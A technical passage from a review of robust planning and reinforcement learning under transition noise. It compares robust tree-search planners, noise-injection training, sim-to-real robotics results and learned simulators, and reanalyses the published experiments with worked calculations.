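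If the simulator is deterministic, the uncertainty set in RSS is the same as R-contamination and only shortens the planner's horizon, so RSS cannot find the dangerous places by itself. It needs to be given a larger ρ where the model is wrong.

Shazman and colleagues gave it this information in their experiments. On an 8×8 frozen lake, the player really moved in the intended direction with a probability of only 0.4. The model was correct except in squares next to a hole, where it set this probability to 0.4 + ρ. The planner knew which squares these were and the exact size of the error, and it used the robust update only there. With m = 50, H = 3 and 1,000 runs per setting, the average discounted returns were:

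| Model error ρ beside holes | RSS | Ordinary sparse sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

Ordinary sparse sampling with the true model scored 0.249. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the two methods are indistinguishable at ρ = 0.1, but RSS is clearly better from 0.2 onwards. RSS still recovers only part of the score that ordinary sparse sampling loses when it uses the wrong model instead of the true one (22% at ρ = 0.6).

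The second test was CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole for 200 steps. An episode failed once the pole leaned more than 0.2 radians. Random noise disturbed the pole's angle and was much stronger in two narrow zones of the track, but the model had weak noise everywhere. Shazman and colleagues varied the noise's standard deviation in the zones from 0.07 to 0.15 radians and kept it at 0.001 elsewhere. The performance of RSS hardly changed across this range. It was worse than that of ordinary sparse sampling at the low end and better at the high end.

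The uncertainty set may explain why. By the formula in the paper, ρ in the zones ranges from about 0.94 to 0.96, so at every noise level the planner treats entering a zone as almost certain failure. It therefore avoids moderately dangerous zones about as much as very dangerous ones, although this much caution is worthwhile only when the zones are very dangerous.

### Robust-Power-UCT

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti et al., 2025) adds a worst-case update to MCTS. Its planner, Robust-Power-UCT, estimates an action's transition probabilities from how often each next state follows it. An adversary may replace this estimated distribution with any other within a radius ρ, measured by total variation, chi-square or Wasserstein distance. The action's value is its reward plus γ times the lowest expected next-state value the adversary can produce.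 A second adversary can alter the rewards, but the experiments do not use it.

The value of a state is a power mean of its action values:

V(s) = [ Σ_a (N_a/N) Q(s, a)^p ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, V is the average over all tries, as in ordinary MCTS. A larger p brings V closer to the value of the best action. If the planner tries an action worth 0.8 in three quarters of its tries and one worth 0.4 in the rest, V is 0.70 for p = 1, 0.72 for p = 2 and 0.78 for p = 10.

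Dam and colleagues prove that, after n simulations, the average error of the value at the top of the tree is at most a constant divided by √n, the same rate as for ordinary MCTS. They say they cannot determine how the constant depends on the numbers of states and actions or on the depth. Rare noise makes the constant very large because the proof contains the factor q^(−α) for a next state of probability q, with α greater than 2. An outcome with a probability of 1% therefore contributes a factor of more than 10,000.

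Each update takes time proportional to S log S, where S is the number of states. This is only slightly more than ordinary value iteration needs for one action in a sweep, but the planner repeats the update throughout the search.

The main experiment used a 4×4 frozen lake where a slip replaces the chosen action with a random one. The slip rate in the model could differ from the real one. Dam and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 and used 4,000 simulations. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of 100 runs that reached the goal at real slip rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5:

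| Slip rate in the model | Standard | Total variation | Chi-square | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 71 / 34 | 100 / 71 / 39 | 100 / 62 / 33 | 100 / 72 / 45 |
| 0.1 | 65 / 41 / 21 | 68 / 42 / 24 | 95 / 65 / 35 | 97 / 68 / 38 |
| 0.2 | 35 / 22 / 12 | 38 / 25 / 15 | 75 / 48 / 25 | 78 / 45 / 28 |
| 0.3 | 15 / 10 / 7 | 18 / 12 / 8 | 55 / 35 / 18 | 58 / 32 / 20 |
| 0.4 | 8 / 6 / 4 | 10 / 7 / 5 | 35 / 22 / 12 | 38 / 25 / 15 |
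| 0.5 | 5 / 4 / 3 | 6 / 4 / 3 | 25 / 15 / 8 | 28 / 18 / 10 |

If the model includes slips, the chi-square and Wasserstein planners do far better than the standard one. When both the model and the real lake have a slip rate of 0.3, they succeed in 35% and 32% of runs, compared with 10% for the standard planner. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for uncertainty helps even when the model is correct.

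The top row suggests another explanation. At a real slip rate of 0.3, the standard planner reaches the goal in 71% of runs with a model that has no slips, but in only 10% with the correct model. A thorough search of the correct model would find a policy at least as good as the one from the wrong model, so the search must have failed. The robust planners were less affected by this failure, so their advantage in the lower rows is not evidence that they tolerate model errors better.

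In the top row, the planner's model leaves out the noise, and the robust planners have almost no advantage. The standard map left little room for one, because every route to the goal involves at least four chances of slipping into a hole, each with a probability of a quarter of the slip rate. At a slip rate of 0.3, no policy can therefore succeed in more than 0.925⁴ = 73% of runs. At 0.5, the Wasserstein planner reached the goal in 45% of runs and the standard planner in 34%, but with 100 runs each, this difference could be due to chance.

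A chi-square adversary cannot add outcomes to a deterministic model, so with no slips in the model, this planner should behave like the standard one. The two scored 62% and 71%, which gives an idea of how large chance differences are. The results for a real slip rate of 0.1 are harder to explain. By the same argument, no policy on the standard map can succeed more than about 90% of the time, but all four planners reached the goal in every run with the slip-free model. The map or the slips in the code may differ from the description.

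Dam and colleagues also tested a betting game where the player starts with 5 units and tries to reach 10. They report that the robust planners had more consistent success rates when the real chance of winning a bet differed from the model's. They attribute this to the robust planners' smaller bets, whereas the standard planner staked everything at once if the chance of winning in the model was 0.5 or more.

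This explanation does not fit the game. A player who stakes everything wins 60% of the time if the chance of winning each bet is 0.6, and 40% of the time if it is 0.4. A player who bets one unit at a time wins 88% of the time at 0.6 but only 12% at 0.4. Small bets are therefore better only when the odds favor the player. A standard planner that stakes everything when the chance is 0.6 has again missed the best policy in its own model.

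### CAR-MCTS

CAR-MCTS, by Massas and Indelman, deals directly with outcomes that the samples have missed. It tracks the total probability of the sampled next states and calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of the rest.

Suppose an action's sampled next states have a combined probability of 99% in the model, ten steps remain after the move, and each reward is between 0 and 1. The unsampled 1% then adds between 0 and 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the action's value. If the sampled states contribute 6.0, the action is worth between 6.0 and 6.1. The same calculation applies at every level of the tree.

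The planner uses these limits in each simulation:

1. Move down the tree, always choosing the action with the highest upper limit, and draw next states from the model.
2. Add any new next state to the tree.
3. On the way back up, recalculate the value and both limits of each action on the path. For these calculations, an adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst. All unsampled outcomes together count as one outcome.
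4. Discard every action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit.
5. Stop if the lower limit of one action at the top exceeds the upper limits of all the others.

If the simulations run out first, the planner takes the action with the highest robust value, counting only the sampled outcomes.

The guarantees of RSS and Robust-Power-UCT hold on average or with high probability. CAR-MCTS gives bounds on the robust value that always hold, however few samples the planner has drawn, and that tighten toward this value as the tree fills up. The proof for the best action assumes rectangularity, but Massas and Indelman also prove bounds for a fixed policy without that assumption.

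The calculation needs the model's probability for every sampled next state, whereas sparse sampling needs only random draws. The limits are also wide when a disaster carries a large penalty. If rewards range from −100 to −1, the missing 1% in the example could contribute anything from −10 to −0.1, because the lower limit allows for a disaster at every step. At the cliff, the two routes differ by only two steps, so the planner would have to sample most of the displacements before it could discard either route.

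In the experiments, the adversary could choose only next states that were possible under the model. With a noise-free model, CAR-MCTS would therefore have had no protection against displacements.

Massas and Indelman compared the planners on a 16×16 lake with their ring noise, where a slip could reach up to eight squares away. The real slip rate was 0.05, and they set ρ to match the error in the model's assumed rate. When planning 11 steps ahead, CAR-MCTS had a return close to the maximum at assumed rates up to 0.5 but did worse at 0.6. The returns of ordinary UCT and Robust-Power-UCT fell sharply as the assumed rate rose. They ran each setting 20 times.

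In a larger test with 500 runs per setting, the planners looked three steps ahead and the real slip rate was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. In some settings the model's slip rate was far too low, such as 0.01 when the real rate was 0.3. CAR-MCTS had the highest or nearly the highest success rate in every setting. RSS often did no better than ordinary UCT, even though it used 584 to 4,368 samples per decision, compared with 60 for the MCTS planners.

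CAR-MCTS was also much faster than Robust-Power-UCT on large grids, though slower on the smallest. As the number of states grew from 100 to more than a million, CAR-MCTS's time per decision stayed at 5–6 milliseconds, while Robust-Power-UCT's rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds. In this test, every move could lead to every state, which is the worst case for a planner that computes with full transition rows. With local noise, each row has only a few entries, and a version of Robust-Power-UCT limited to those entries would not slow down in this way.

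RSS was the fastest planner for very short plans. With two samples per action, a decision took less than a millisecond at depth 1 and more than 200 milliseconds at depth 5. At depth 6, it exceeded the limit of 20 seconds. The tree grows eightfold per level, so depth 6 should take about two seconds. Part of the jump probably comes from the implementation.

The early stopping rule works well with enough simulations. With 100 or 200 per decision, CAR-MCTS often proved its choice optimal in about half of the decisions or more. With 500 or 1,000, it did so in nearly all of them over much of the tested range. "Optimal" here means optimal for the robust problem over the planning depth, so the proof's value depends on the quality of the model and the choice of ρ.

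### Why the experiments disagree

The three robust planners faced different errors in their designers' main tests on the frozen lake:

| Planner | Error in the model | Information about the error | Search per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | Too little slipping, only beside holes | Exact places and size | About 8 million samples |
| Robust-Power-UCT | Too little or too much slipping everywhere | None; ρ fixed at 0.5 | 4,000 simulations |
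| CAR-MCTS | Mostly too much slipping everywhere | Smallest ρ that covers the error | 20–200 simulations |

Robust-Power-UCT did well in the tests by Dam and colleagues and poorly in those by Massas and Indelman, but these results may be compatible. Massas and Indelman describe only total variation sets. In the tests by Dam and colleagues, the chi-square and Wasserstein versions did well, but the total variation version was barely better than the standard planner. The planner also had far fewer simulations and many more possible next states in the tests by Massas and Indelman.

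RSS lost two advantages in the later comparison. It had two to four samples per action instead of 50, and the error was the same everywhere, so it could no longer be cautious only beside holes. With four samples and ρ = 0.25, the robust update replaces the best of the four with 0, and a single lucky or unlucky draw can decide the ranking. Indelman co-authored both RSS and CAR-MCTS, so a misunderstanding of RSS probably doesn't explain the result.

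CAR-MCTS may succeed for a simpler reason than robustness. On this lake, a slip from a single square can end in at least 81 different squares, most with a probability below 1%. With twenty simulations, the planner never samples most of these squares, and it counts unsampled outcomes as worth 0 when it makes its final choice. It therefore ranks actions mainly by the value of their intended next squares, much as a noise-free planner would. This is a good approximation because the real slip rate is only 0.05.

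The drop at an assumed slip rate of 0.6 fits this explanation. At 0.5, the intended move has a probability of about 0.5 and ρ is about 0.45, so the adversary cannot remove the move completely. At 0.6, the intended move has a probability of about 0.4 and ρ is 0.54, so the adversary can remove it completely, which leaves little to distinguish the actions.

Standard tree search also did better in both studies when its model contained less slipping, even when the real system slipped more. The obvious control is therefore standard MCTS with a noise-free model and a new search after every move. Dam and colleagues include this control in their top row, where it matches the best robust planner at a real slip rate of 0.3. Massas and Indelman come close to this control with an assumed slip rate of 0.01.

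It is unclear whether worst-case updates help tree search because they protect against model errors or because they compensate for too few simulations. An experiment could separate these explanations by running enough simulations for the standard planner to find the best policy in its own model. If a robust planner still performed better when the model was wrong, its advantage would come from protection against model errors.

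None of these experiments moves the agent to a square near the one where it would have landed, and none tests noise that occurs about 1% of the time and is missing from the model. At the cliff, a planner with a noise-free simulator would need an adversary limited by distance. Only the Wasserstein version of Robust-Power-UCT has this limit, and Dam and colleagues tested it only with a radius of 0.5 on the lake.

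## Training policies in a simulator with added noise

A tree-search planner has to resample the same rare displacements before every move. A learner can encounter them during training instead if its simulator includes local transition noise. It then trains on P_ε rather than P, so its value estimates account for the displacements, and the trained policy needs no search when the agent acts.

When noise is rare, an agent still needs a lot of practice to learn its effects. At the cliff, with 1% noise in the simulator, an agent on the edge row falls about once in 40 trips. After 20 trips, there is a 60% chance that it has never fallen and so has learned nothing about the danger.

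### Four ways to disturb a simulator

Randomly displacing the state reproduces local transition noise exactly if the simulator uses the right noise rate and neighbourhood and draws each displacement independently. This is easy to implement on a grid, but in a physics simulator, moving an object directly can put it inside a table or another object.

Random forces avoid this problem because the simulator still computes the motion. A force of 2 newtons applied to a 1 kg object for a tenth of a second shifts it by 1 cm and changes its speed by 0.2 m/s. The object then drifts another 2 cm every tenth of a second until something corrects it. If the state includes both position and speed, these changes are a small displacement from the predicted state, so random forces approximate local transition noise. Most experiments apply a force at every step, which corresponds to a noise rate of 100% with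 small displacements.

Randomising physical parameters, usually called domain randomisation, does not reproduce random local errors in state transitions. The simulator draws a mass or a friction coefficient at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end, so all the errors in that episode have the same cause. Suppose each step pushes an object a distance h to the left or right and nothing corrects the error. If the direction is random at every step, the typical error after 100 steps is 10h. If the simulator draws the direction once per episode, the error is 100h.

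A trained adversary chooses disturbances to reduce the agent's reward. Luo (2024), in *Policy Optimization in Robust Markov Decision Processes with Transition Gradient Theorem*, alternates between training a policy and training an adversary that selects the transition function. Hwang and Hong's pessimistic agent is another example. Such adversaries do not reproduce random displacement either, because they favour the most harmful outcomes. Training against them can still prepare a policy for random displacement if they can move the agent to the same neighbouring states.

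### The Indoor-Training Effect

Bono and colleagues found many games in which agents trained without noise performed better in noisy conditions than agents trained with it. They named this the Indoor-Training Effect, by analogy with a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors before playing in the wind.

They wrote simplified versions of three Atari games and created 60 variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The variants differed in their layouts, in the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle, and in the amount of noise. For the noisy variants, the program first listed every reachable state and computed the full transition table. It then changed each entry to

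P_δ(j | i, a) = (|S| P(j | i, a) + δ_j) / (|S| + Σ_k δ_k)

where |S| is the number of states and each δ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0. The spread of this distribution was 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. The program made new draws before each game.

Bono and colleagues compared agents trained on the noisy game with agents trained on the original game, testing both on the noisy game. They used two learning rules, Q-learning and SARSA, each with two exploration methods. They trained 500 agents per condition for 1,000 games each and ran ten test games after every ten training games.

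On the largest Pac-Man layout, agents trained without noise scored higher than those trained with it, at both noise levels and with both learning rules and both exploration methods. The same happened on two smaller layouts with several kinds of ghost. In Pong and Breakout, agents trained without noise did at least as well as the others. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents per condition, even a small difference can be significant. A test with DQN, using 50 agents and 10,000 games, gave consistent results.

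The effect also appeared when the game's rules changed more meaningfully. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against them. A smaller advantage appeared in Pong when the paddle's behaviour changed between training and testing, although the paper's text and figure caption differ on which behaviour the agents trained with.

Agents trained without noise did not always perform better. To find out why, Bono and colleagues recorded which state-action pairs each kind of agent had tried and calculated the share that only one of the two had tried. This share was higher on average in games where training with noise worked better. A table-based agent has no experience to guide it in a state it never visited, so it may act badly when noise takes it there. Training with noise loses this advantage if both agents have explored the same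 state-action pairs.

A second analysis conflicts with this result. Bono and colleagues report a positive correlation between the share and the advantage of training *without* noise, 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. By their definitions, this would mean that greater differences in exploration favour training without noise. They may have subtracted the scores in the opposite order from the one they state. Neither analysis varies exploration while keeping everything else fixed, so neither can show that exploration causes the difference in scores.

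### Why the best policy can be hard to learn

These results are consistent with the definition of an optimal policy. No policy, however it was trained, can beat the best policy for the noisy game in that game, but an agent that trains for 1,000 games may not find that best policy. Training without noise gives better results when ignoring the noise hurts performance less than the added difficulty of learning with it does. Dam and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tree search, where the standard planner did far better with a slip-free model than with the correct one.

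In the cliff task, noise disrupts learning by making the agent's route depend on how recently it fell. Q-learning moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new result, and Bono and colleagues used α = 0.05. At that rate, one fall lowers the estimated value of an edge move by about 0.05 × 95.5 = 4.8, although at 1% noise the edge route's true value is only 0.36 below the detour's. Without another fall, the excess drop takes about 50 visits to shrink to 0.36. After several hundred visits without a fall, the estimate barely reflects the risk. A smaller α averages over more visits, but the agent then needs more training.

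The noise in these games also did little to favor a different policy. The formula gives about half of the previously impossible transitions a negative probability. If the program sets these to zero and the spread is a standard deviation, about 4% of the probability goes to random states at low noise and about 17% at high noise. These states can be anywhere in the game, so Pac-Man might jump across the maze or eaten food might reappear.

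Averaged over many games, every action has the same chance of such a jump, and the jump has the same expected value wherever it starts. As with R-contamination, this adds a constant to every action value and lowers the discount factor, here from 0.9 to about 0.87 or 0.75. The constant can affect decisions about ending the game, and the argument is only approximate if the player often repeats the same move in the same state within one game. Even so, a policy from the noise-free game should usually work well in the noisy one.

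Local transition noise can make a particular route dangerous, and learning about the noise can then be much more useful. Bono and colleagues' noise-injection experiments therefore do not show that an agent that will walk beside a cliff should first train without noise.

Experience from a noise-free setting can also do harm. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) examines language-model agents that build up written skills from earlier tasks. In one comparison, agents with skills from a noise-free setting solved six spreadsheet tasks without noise but failed them with noise, while the reverse happened on one task. An agent without the skills solved all six with noise. The noise was in the information the agents received, so this is only indirect evidence about transition errors.

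### Random forces and real robots

The clearest evidence that noise in training can help comes from robotics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained an arm to push objects in a simulator with randomised physics. The policy performed about as well on a real arm as in the simulator, without any training on the real arm.

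Three years later, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, asked whether the simulator needed so many random parameters. They compared parameter randomisation with random forces, which had an average of zero and changed at every simulation step. The arm had to reach a point, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. The table gives the results on the real arm for policies that used only the current observation:

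| Noise in training | Reached the point | Pushed to target | Slid to target | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces and observation errors | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Reaching and pushing had 21 attempts per method, and sliding had seven. Random forces beat no noise in the first two tasks by too much to be chance. They also clearly beat random parameters at pushing, but their lead at reaching could be chance. No method was reliable at sliding, and the policies that let fewer objects fall never reached the target.

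Part of the advantage may again come from easier learning. In the simulator, under the same disturbances as in training, the random-force policy pushed the block to the target in every trial. The random-parameter policy did so in only 55% of trials, so it had not mastered its own training task. Random forces were also easier to set up because they required choosing 7 to 13 ranges instead of 31 to 67. Valassakis and colleagues spent several days tuning the random parameters and only a few hours tuning the forces.

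Policies that could use past observations to infer the robot's physics mostly did worse than the simple ones. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the episodes were too short to infer much, or that these policies needed more tuning.

For walking robots, random forces alone were less effective. In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) compared two disturbances of the joint motors, a random torque that changed at every control step and a torque offset that stayed constant for the whole episode. They tested the policies in a second simulator, where a four-legged robot had eight seconds to walk 2.5 metres and climb at least one step. Each setting used 50 different staircases.

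When the robot's body was heavier or lighter than in training, policies trained with constant torque offsets had success rates 53% higher on average than policies trained with changing torques. A wrong mass affects every step in the same way, so a constant offset imitates it better. Using the offset in half of the training simulators and changing torques in the other half worked about as well as the offset alone, but adding both in every simulator was less effective. Changing torques would match independent displacements more closely, but these tests did not include any such displacements.

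### Independent and lasting errors in driving

Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, disturbed the steering and acceleration of simulated cars to test five driving planners. Independent noise changed at every step. Correlated noise changed gradually, with errors that persisted for about half a second, as a gust of wind might. The table gives the scores out of 100 at the highest noise level, with the other road users replaying recorded traffic:

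| Planner | How it works | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Fixed rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

The correlated noise did more harm even though its typical size at any moment was about half that of the independent noise. Its errors tend to point the same way for several steps, so they cancel less. If the planner makes no corrections at ten steps per second, the correlated noise's accumulated effect on the steering after several seconds is about 1.6 times that of the independent noise. A benchmark with only independent errors would therefore make most of these planners look more robust than they are.

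Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL copes well because random exploration during training sometimes makes the car take an unplanned action and recover from the result. This is plausible, because CaRL learns from these actions, much as SARSA includes exploration in its value estimates. But the experiment adds noise only during testing and does not vary the exploration in training. CaRL's robustness could also come from learning with rewards similar to the test score, or from practising driving instead of copying recorded drivers. The imitation planners had also trained on some disturbed states, yet their scores fell sharply. Training CaRL with different amounts of noise and the same rewards would test the explanation.

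An agent can also keep learning after the system changes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DQN and two other neural-network methods, A2C and PPO. The agents crossed a 30×30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 episodes, the obstacles began to move, and training continued for another 150. The table gives the average success rates over five runs:

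| Method | Last 50 episodes before the change | All 150 episodes after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 96% | 80% | 91% |
| A2C | 81% | 59% | 44% |
| PPO | 73% | 46% | 40% |

DQN recovered best from this change but did worst when the agent's starting position changed instead. The experiment shows that 150 episodes of further training may not be enough to recover, even from a change that remains in place throughout. It does not test local transition noise, since the agent's own moves stayed exact, or compare continued learning with adding noise to the original training.

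### Sticky actions as a standard test

Sticky actions began as a way to test whether agents had memorised sequences of moves in Atari games. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework, made them the default. In its experiments, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and a stronger successor, Rainbow, but Rainbow still outscored DQN. In Space Invaders, Rainbow's score seemed to improve.

The disturbance is milder than its 25% rate suggests. Suppose an agent chooses a new action every four frames, and at each frame the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. The old action lasts all four frames with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, and on average the new action starts only a third of a frame late. An agent that reacts to the screen can usually correct for this delay, but a memorised sequence can fail once its timing is off.

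*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the 25% sticky-action rate in all its experiments. *First return, then explore* (2020) combined sticky actions with random periods of inactivity to evaluate its program, Go-Explore. More recently, *STORI* modified games such as Breakout and Boxing to let researchers control several kinds of randomness separately. Separate control is useful because a good score with sticky actions is evidence that an agent tolerates delayed actions, but not that it can recover from a jump to a neighbouring state.

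### Errors in learned simulators

A simulator learned from data contains errors even before anyone adds noise. *Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about rare actions, for which it has few examples. Suppose a common action is worth 10 and a rare one 9.9. If the simulator overestimates the rare action's value by 2%, the agent wrongly chooses the rare action.

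Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also favours actions whose values are overestimated. If four actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.03 too high on average. Extra random noise does not remove this error, because the simulator's error is the same each time the agent returns to a given state.

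Sim2Act changes the simulator as well as the policy. While the simulator learns from historical data, an adversary gives more weight to the actions with the largest prediction errors, so the simulator has to correct those errors first. The policy then trains on groups of slightly disturbed states. In each group, it becomes more likely to repeat actions whose predicted reward is above the group's average. Cao and colleagues intend this comparison to make the policy robust without making it avoid every risky action.

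The tests of Sim2Act used three sets of supply-chain records and a score that adds average profit and the share of deliveries on time. On the largest set, disturbances lowered Sim2Act's score from 1.123 to 1.122 and that of Sim2Dec, the method it builds on, from 1.103 to 1.034. In the worst 5% of cases, Sim2Act scored 0.61 under disturbance and Sim2Dec 0.53. Sim2Act also scored higher on all three sets without disturbances, so in these tests its robustness came with no apparent loss of performance under normal conditions.

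Cao and colleagues define robustness by the rewards that the learned simulator predicts, and they did not test the policy in a real supply chain. If the simulator is wrong about an action, the policy can appear robust and still fail in a real one.

Errors can also accumulate when a learned simulator uses each predicted state as the input for its next prediction. Suppose every prediction adds an error of at most δ, and the dynamics multiply an existing error by K. After H steps, the total error is at most

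δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1))

With δ = 1 mm and H = 50, this is about 1 cm for K = 0.9, 5 cm for K = 1 and 1.16 m for K = 1.1. A simulator that is accurate for one step can therefore be useless for long predictions if the system amplifies small differences.

Errors in probabilities multiply in a similar way. Wibowo and colleagues give a formula, from earlier work, in which the ratio of a path's probability in the model to its real probability is the product of the ratios at each step. If a noise-free model omits a 1% chance of displacement at each step, it makes each planned step 1/0.99 times as likely as it really is. Over 100 steps, it overstates the probability of a path without displacements by a factor of 2.7, and it gives every path with a displacement a probability of zero.

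Short simulations that start from observed states limit both problems. Correcting a robot's actions with a world model during a task has the same advantage, because each new observation removes the prediction error accumulated so far. A policy trained entirely on long simulated episodes gets no such correction until it runs on the real system.

### What training noise costs in a quiet system

An agent trained with 1% noise takes the 12-step detour at the cliff. If the real system has no noise, the agent could have finished in 10 steps. On open ground, the same training would add almost no steps, because the noise hardly changes the best route.

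Campanaro and colleagues warn that badly chosen ranges for the random parameters can make a robot's policy overly conservative. Some robots do not need the randomisation. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), policies trained without it worked on a real four-legged robot at several gaits and speeds. The paper recommends adding randomisation only when tests in another simulator show a clear need. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022), however, randomisation was needed because a controller trained without it made a real robot move shakily.

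Too much noise can prevent an agent from learning a skill. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), random pushes made a two-legged robot more robust in some tasks but kept it from learning to jump or to stop and stand. Campanaro and colleagues found that even small random forces on a four-legged robot's body led it to hop on all four legs, a gait that resisted pushes but used too much energy. Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues compared four randomisation strategies on a robot arm and found that more randomisation helped on the real robot but could interfere with learning.

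One response is to add the noise in stages. The two-legged robot was trained with randomised physics only in the third stage, after it had learned the basic movements. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) is another attempt to combine robustness with good performance. Its four-legged robot followed a speed command more accurately than a baseline in five real-world settings, although this comparison does not isolate how much the added noise reduces performance.

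Training with noise can improve performance even in a system without noise. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained language-model agents with unclear instructions and faulty tool results, and they also improved on tests without noise. But the amount of noise mattered, and when the researchers stopped controlling how it was introduced, the agents did worse than agents trained without noise. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that had observation noise only in training still beat the baselines at their main task but did clearly worse on a second goal. Neither experiment used transition noise.

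A designer who does not know whether the real system is noisy can weigh the harm of training for noise that is absent against the harm of ignoring noise that is present. Suppose the cliff has either no noise or 1% noise, and a fall has a penalty of 100. The detour has a total penalty of 12 either way, while the edge has an average total penalty of 10 without noise and 12.36 with it. Training for the detour is better on average only if the probability of noise exceeds 2/2.36, or 85%. This threshold falls to 43% if the possible noise rate is 2%, and to 8% if the rate is 1% but a fall has a penalty of 1,000. A simulator can include this uncertainty by adding noise to only some episodes, in the estimated proportion, so that the agent learns the route with the lowest average total penalty.
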